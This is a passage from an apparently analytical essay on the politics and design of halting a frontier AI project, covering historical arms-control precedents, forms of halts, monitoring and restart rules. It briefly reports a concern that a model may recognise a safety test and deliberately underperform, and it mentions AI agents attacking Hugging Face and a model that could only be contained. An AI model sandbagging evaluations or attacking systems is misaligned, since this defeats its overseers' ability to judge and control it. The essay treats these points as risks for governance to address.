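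These decisions made it harder for Carter to defend SALT II at home. He had signed the treaty, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979. Opponents said it would worsen an imbalance he had already created by cancelling or delaying weapons. Senator Henry Jackson, a hawk in Carter's own party, compared the treaty to appeasement at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, came out against it too. Baker planned to run for president, and Carter's staff had predicted that he would at least make the administration pay "a huge and well-publicized price".

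The administration then turned to Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat whose judgement on military matters other senators trusted. Nunn and two colleagues asked for the defence budget to grow by at least 4–5% a year after inflation, more than the 3% Carter had requested. Carter resisted, partly because inflation was high and senators on the left objected to raising military spending to win votes. He offered about 4% on 12 December. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter withdrew the treaty. The political scientist Dan Caldwell, whose work Kreps and colleagues cite, thinks the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in August.

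Carter lost the 1980 election heavily, but nobody can say how much his restraint contributed. Inflation was high, Iran was holding American hostages, and many voters resented his treaty giving the Panama Canal to Panama. The discovery of a Soviet brigade in Cuba had also made his government look badly informed. Still, his experience suggests that each act of restraint can make the next one harder to defend, because critics treat them as a pattern. A president who had already delayed one training run for safety might face more opposition to a full halt.

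### What Americans say about slowing AI

Polls show broad support for caution in AI. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed.

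Neither question said that China would continue, so neither result shows how many Americans would support halting alone. Mattes and Weeks's experiment suggests that the number would be lower than those results, since even hawks lost support when they held back against China. People may also care less than a poll implies. A majority of Americans supported New START in December 2010, according to a Pew survey, but 83% had heard little or nothing about it. If voters are barely following the issue, a president can't rely on them to defend a halt against organised opponents.

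Both AI polls also came before the incidents of 2026, which may have made Americans more cautious. But a president would need to know whether they would stay cautious after six months of news about Chinese progress.

### Pressures on an American president

The potential financial losses are a strong argument against a halt. By July 2026, roughly 40% of the value of the US stock market depended on expectations about AI, according to Axios, which calls AI data centre construction the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. If the shares in that 40% fell by a quarter and all others held steady, the whole market would fall by 10%. The fall would come within hours of the president's announcement, while any benefit from the halt might never be visible.

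A halt wouldn't necessarily cause such a fall, because companies could go on selling their existing models. But a national halt of unknown length would be a much bigger event than Anthropic's six-week delay. Investors value AI companies partly for their future models, so the president would have to expect some losses and angry shareholders, many of them saving for retirement.

The other pressure is competition with China. In May 2025 Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved" to AI under its control. Trump has sounded more certain. According to VOA, he called superintelligence "almost completely good" in Shenzhen in November 2026, though he added that it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it".

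Leaders also face pressure to halt. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, urged Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system 1,000 times smarter than they were. A president could also quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said in July that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development. Altman said OpenAI had even helped word the employees' letter that called for an international slowdown.

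These allies would help some presidents more than others. A Democrat who halted would have Ansari's support but could expect Republicans to call the decision surrender. Trump has the hawk's reputation because he has promised not to slow AI down, so Republicans who disliked a halt might still find it hard to oppose him. Nixon's aide Alexander Haig similarly judged in 1972 that right-wing critics of SALT I "have nowhere else to go."

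Trump also can't run for president again, so he would not face the voters after a halt, though his party would. A halt would probably do him less political harm than it would most American politicians. Judging by his statements, the main obstacle seems to be his own view of the danger rather than political harm at home.

### Leaders without competitive elections

Goldfien argues that the hawk's advantage depends on elections. An autocrat doesn't need to persuade voters, so his own willingness to cooperate matters most, and doves are more willing than hawks. Goldfien therefore expects democratic hawks and autocratic doves to be the best peacemakers. His examples are Ronald Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev, and Menachem Begin of Israel with Anwar Sadat of Egypt.

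Some autocrats do answer to generals or senior party members. Goldfien replies that these people usually know as much about foreign affairs as the leader, so a hawk has no special power to convince them. This explains why being a hawk helps an autocrat less, but restraint can still be risky. Informed colleagues can decide that a leader has given away too much and act without waiting for an election.

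Nikita Khrushchev's career shows both a Soviet leader's freedom to order restraint and the risk of doing so. In January 1960 he announced that he would cut the armed forces by 1.2 million men, which would have ended many officers' careers. He suspended the cuts in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, and resumed nuclear testing weeks later. He could still agree to the test ban treaty in 1963 without winning over a legislature. His colleagues removed him in October 1964, but they complained mainly about failed farm policies, constant reorganisations and his erratic style, including his gamble in Cuba. Restraint towards the United States was at most a small part of their case.

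Xi Jinping seems freer to reverse course than Khrushchev was. China abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018, and in October 2025 the Communist Party expelled He Weidong, one of the two generals ranked directly below Xi in the military command. Xi also abandoned his strict Covid policy within weeks at the end of 2022, after defending it for nearly three years. That reversal followed protests in several cities, so public opinion does constrain him somewhat. But he could probably order a halt without much political damage at home, if he believed one was necessary.

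A secret AGI project might change this slightly. Goldfien assumes that the elite knows what the leader knows, but only a few scientists and officials would have seen a dangerous model's test results. Generals who had not seen them would, like American voters, know less than the leader, and might trust a halt more if the leader was known for wanting to win.

The low political risk to Xi at home would also make a Chinese halt less convincing to Washington. He would risk less than an American president who halted publicly, so he would have to show that he meant it in other ways, such as by letting inspectors in.

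### What would lower the price

Sharing the decision with Congress would spread the blame. If leaders of both parties had seen the evidence and endorsed the halt, neither party could easily attack it later. The alternative is to act alone, as Obama did when he made the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty. Kreps and colleagues point out that this avoided the political difficulty of ratification but left the agreement without bipartisan support, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Opposition members of Congress also have a reason to refuse to share the blame, since they could more easily use a failed halt against a president who had ordered it alone.

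A rule adopted in advance could help in two ways. If a law made a safety board responsible for the halt, the board would take some of the blame for a lost lead. In the earlier example, the president would prefer to halt if this reduced the harm to the president from losing the lead after a halt from 10 to less than 6.5. A president who ignored the board's vote would also find it harder to escape blame for a disaster. If that raised the harm to the president from a catastrophe from 25 to more than 60, the president would again prefer to halt. But the rule would need to be in place for some time before the danger arose, because a law passed in the middle of a race would look like the president's own decision.

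A visible accident would persuade people who don't trust classified evidence. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". But the political effect might fade, as Obama's gain in approval did. If a president halted the project while the public was frightened, the fear could be gone within a few months, and the rival would have gained ground. A safety gate is also meant to halt the project before an accident happens.

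Reciprocity would help the leader most, because people could see that the halt had changed the rival's behaviour. In Mattes and Weeks's experiment, restraint was popular only when the rival reciprocated and the leader was a hawk. But a president who halts first can't know whether the rival will follow. Announcing a trial halt with a review date would limit the political risk, because if the rival refused, restarting would look like part of the plan.

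## What form of halt would be most likely to last?

A president considering a halt has to decide what would end it. The state could stop until it solves the safety problem, for a set number of months, for as long as the rival holds back too, or until its lead shrinks to a set minimum. The choice affects how long the halt lasts and whether the president orders it at all.

### Four ways to end a halt

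| Form | What ends it | What the rival can exploit | Would the state stop? | Would the rival believe it? | Would it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Evidence of safety | The leader's promise to wait | Unlikely to stop alone | Doubtful, because the leader is promising to risk its whole lead | Only if the rival stops too |
| Fixed-term | A date | Knowing when the leader will restart | Likely, if the term is short | Fairly easily, because the promise is small | Until the date |
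| Conditional | A breach by the rival | Doubt about what counts as a breach | Likely, if it can detect breaches | Only if it also believes the threat to restart | While both sides can check |
| Lead-limited | The lead falling to a minimum | Uncertainty about the size of the lead | Likely | Probably, but it will expect an early restart | A few months, if the rival continues |

An open-ended halt suits a safety gate best, because only evidence of safety ends it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI proposes a worldwide halt until researchers have "justified confidence" that they can go on without a catastrophe. A state that made this promise alone would lose its lead if the research took too long. Few presidents would agree to that, and a rival would have good reason to doubt a president who did.

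A halt with a fixed term limits how much ground the leader can lose. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a leader whose rival is six months behind. A rival that cheats gains ground until the leader restarts, either because it detects the cheating or because the term ends. If the term is shorter than the time the rival needs to catch up, the leader stays ahead even if it detects nothing. But the end date isn't tied to the danger, so the term may end with the problem unsolved. Eisenhower's one-year moratorium on nuclear tests, for instance, ran out before there was a treaty.

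A conditional halt gives the rival a reason to slow down if it expects the leader to restart after a breach. Gan finds that a leader who takes the danger seriously may be unable to make the threat to restart believable. In one version of his model, racing from the start carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, and a leader who believed that figure would rather keep waiting than restart after a breach. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

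Breaches may also be hard to prove. The *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (July 1963), published by the Office of the Historian, warned that evidence of a test-ban violation would probably always be somewhat ambiguous unless the violation was flagrant. Even if Washington was convinced that a violation had occurred, it might struggle to justify leaving the treaty.

A lead-limited halt, which is roughly what Amodei proposes, also rewards a rival for slowing down. In the earlier example, a leader could halt for five months and keep two months of its six-month lead. If the rival halved its pace, the halt could last ten months. But the leader has only a rough idea of its lead, so a rival could cut the halt short by seeming closer than it is.

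A state could combine these forms by halting for a short term and renewing the halt only if the rival has slowed and the state's lead is still large enough. The short term limits how much the state can lose, the condition gives the rival a reason to slow, and a president can agree to each renewal more easily than to an open-ended promise. This seems the form most likely to last against a rival that has not yet stopped. An open-ended halt becomes realistic only when both states have stopped and each can check that the other has.

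### The readiness problem

Even a joint halt gets harder to keep over time, because both countries go on adding chips. In Gan's model, a rival that broke out at the start would need 12 months to catch the leader, but one that broke out two years later would need only 5.7. Monitoring that can deter a breakout therefore becomes more expensive, and with his illustrative costs the agreement is worth keeping for only 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for what Semafor calls a temporary US–China pause, would need a five-year halt.

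The agreement is also worth keeping for longer if the leader can restart quickly. In Gan's example, needing one month to restart shortens that period from 18.9 months to 14.8, and needing two shortens it to 10.9. A project that can restart quickly therefore risks less by stopping. But the same chips and staff would also let it break out of the agreement quickly, and its rival cannot tell which it intends. In early 1962, according to Time's *The Atom Decision to Test*, President Kennedy wanted inspectors to look for Soviet preparations to test as well as for tests.

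The following year, the Joint Chiefs of Staff made American military preparations a condition of their support for the test ban. The *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* asked for four safeguards, each of which has a rough equivalent in an AI halt.

| Safeguard in 1963 | Equivalent in an AI halt | What a rival might fear |
|---|---|---|
| An "aggressive" programme of underground tests | Safety research and small training runs | Capability research under another name |
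| Modern laboratories that keep their scientists | Keeping the project's researchers together | A team ready to scale |
| Facilities to resume atmospheric tests promptly | Working data centres and a plan to restart | A breakout |
| Better detection of violations | Monitoring of chips and data centres | Spying |

The safeguards helped win the Chiefs' support. In April 1963 the Chiefs had argued that only tests in every environment could keep the United States superior. Burr and Montford think their opposition in the Senate would have doomed a treaty. By August the Chiefs had concluded that even successful Soviet cheating would matter relatively little if the safeguards stayed in place. They also changed their minds because they hoped the treaty would deepen the split between Moscow and Beijing.

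The statement includes no cost estimate for the safeguards. Underground tests were more expensive than atmospheric ones, and Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped both superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. An AI halt with equally broad exceptions might move the race into the research it allowed.

Staying ready to test also took constant effort. The Chiefs worried most that "euphoria" in the West would make it less willing to spend on defence. According to Department of Defense records, they were still reporting on the safeguards in 1977, when they judged that readiness to test had adequate support. In 1992 the United States stopped underground tests as well, and a year later President Clinton required only that it be able to resume testing within two to three years.

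Readiness to resume would be more threatening in an AI halt than American readiness was in 1963, because training runs are much harder to detect than atmospheric nuclear tests were. *AI breakout time*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would limit AI development according to how long a state would need to break out of the halt and reach the dangerous capability. Both states could keep their staff and chips, as long as each stayed far enough from that capability to give the other time to react.

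### What builds up during a halt

While a project is halted, it can still acquire new chips, think of better methods and plan its next experiments. This creates an "overhang", a gap between what the project has built and what it could quickly build. A restart might close that gap in one jump, leaving no intermediate models from which to learn what goes wrong.

Recent growth rates suggest how large that jump could be. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the computing power used to train the best models grows four- to fivefold a year. Better training methods raise the effective growth to more than tenfold, and improvements made after training raise it to more than thirtyfold. If these trends continued during a halt, effective computing power would build up to about 2.3 times its starting level in three months and 30 times in a year.

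A halt would probably stop some of the progress toward AGI. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that researchers find better methods by running experiments, which take computing power. In its model, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. If so, a project that stopped its experiments during a halt would mostly accumulate chips, not better methods. The paper acknowledges that its assumption is contestable, since it rules out AI continuing to improve its own software without more chips.

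The extra chips could also make a restart safer. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. On that assumption, a project that halted for a year could then follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend the rest on safety. If it put half into capability research again, it would advance twice as fast as it would have without the halt. A leader that restarted because its rival was close behind would be tempted to do this, so the overhang is most dangerous when a halt ends under pressure.

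*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* lists built-up progress among the drawbacks of restraint, but argues that people should try hard to be able to restrain AI development when safety requires it.

A state also has to decide what to do with the chips and researchers that a halt frees. IFP suggests reassigning them to run AI models and develop new applications. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives a similar example, in which companies must use all their computing power to run models.

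Gan's model supports using the computing power freed by a halt for safety research. If the rival keeps racing, the modelled risk of catastrophe is 80% when the leader doesn't halt. A 12-month halt lowers this to 71% if the computing power goes to customers, and to 29% if it goes to safety research. These figures assume that whichever country finishes first can end the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the three risks are 99%, 96% and 94%, so the leader's halt achieves little unless the rival's system also becomes safer.

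### What should reopen the gate?

Before a restart, Hastings-Woodhouse's board would have to accept a new safety case, including a plan for emergencies after staff start using the model. She warns that hasty patches can reinforce the bad behaviour they are meant to remove. She also notes that a model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it. Passing the test that stopped the project would therefore not be enough. A safety method that keeps working as models get larger would be better evidence, and she treats this as a sign that alignment may be relatively easy.

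The researchers who want to restart should not be the only people to judge that evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that one team estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint and another look for ways the safety methods could fail. But both teams would work for the same government, and a rival might suspect them of reopening the gate because that government's lead was running out.

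*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for companies, offers a partial remedy. A developer whose model fails a safety test would stop related work and notify the others, who would stop theirs too. Each would resume only after reaching set safety thresholds. Two states could agree on such thresholds before either had a reason to weaken them.

Safety research may not reach the threshold in time. In Gan's example, a government promises to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 5% a month and to delay development by no more than a year. To keep the first promise, safety research has to make the final model at least 57 times less dangerous. If all computing power goes to safety, the danger halves every 2.9 months, so a reduction that large takes at least 17 months. The government has 30 months, made up of 18 months of development and the year's delay. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive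 as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

An exit rule should therefore specify in advance whether the state will drop the deadline or the safety condition if it can't keep both. A state that drops the deadline stays halted and may finish second, while one that drops the safety condition carries on with a model it can only try to contain, as OpenAI did in October 2026.

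Hastings-Woodhouse would also let the state give up its attempt to build AGI quickly and turn to diplomacy. The state would have more to offer while it was still ahead, so the rule should set a date for that decision well before the lead runs out. At each review, reviewers should also check whether safety research is making progress. In Gan's model, a halt in which safety research achieves nothing only prolongs people's exposure to the existing models.

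### An illustrative halt, month by month

Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China, which moves at 0.8 times America's pre-halt pace. A safety gate fires, and the president announces a three-month halt that will be renewed for another three only if China slows down. Restarting takes a month from the president's order. The president wants to be at least two months ahead when the project is running again, and will renew the halt only if at least 80% sure of that. If China slows down, its pace falls from 0.8 to 0.2 after the first month.

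| Month | What happens | US lead if China continues | US lead if China slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The gate fires; the president announces the halt and its terms | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1 | Engineers find no quick repair; China decides how to respond | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 2 | The board finds the first safety results too weak | 4.4 | 5 |
| 3 | The president has to renew the halt or order a restart | 3.6 | 4.8 |
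| 6 | A second term ends | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 7 | The project is running again | 0.4 | 4 |

At month three, China says it has slowed down. At first, the president thinks this is as likely to be true as false. Without monitoring, the president has only intelligence reports, which are right 60% of the time. Even if they support China's claim, the president is only 60% sure of it, which is not enough to renew the halt. The halt therefore ends even if China was telling the truth, and China then has a strong reason to speed up again.

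If monitors are right 90% of the time, a report that China has slowed makes the president 90% sure that it has, and the halt continues. If they report that China hasn't slowed, the president orders a restart, and the project is running again at month four with a lead of 2.8 months.

Monitoring also protects the second term. Suppose China slows at first but returns to its old pace just after month three. If monitors notice within a month, the American project restarts at month five, still 3.2 months ahead. If nobody notices until the term ends at month six, the project restarts at month seven with a lead of only 1.6 months.

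A restart at month three would mean passing the gate with the safety problem unsolved, so the law would have to specify whether the president may order one against the board's vote, and with what precautions. If China continues at its old pace, the president can delay the decision by only a month, because a restart ordered after month four would leave the project less than two months ahead. The president could use that month to offer China a second term in return for letting monitors in.
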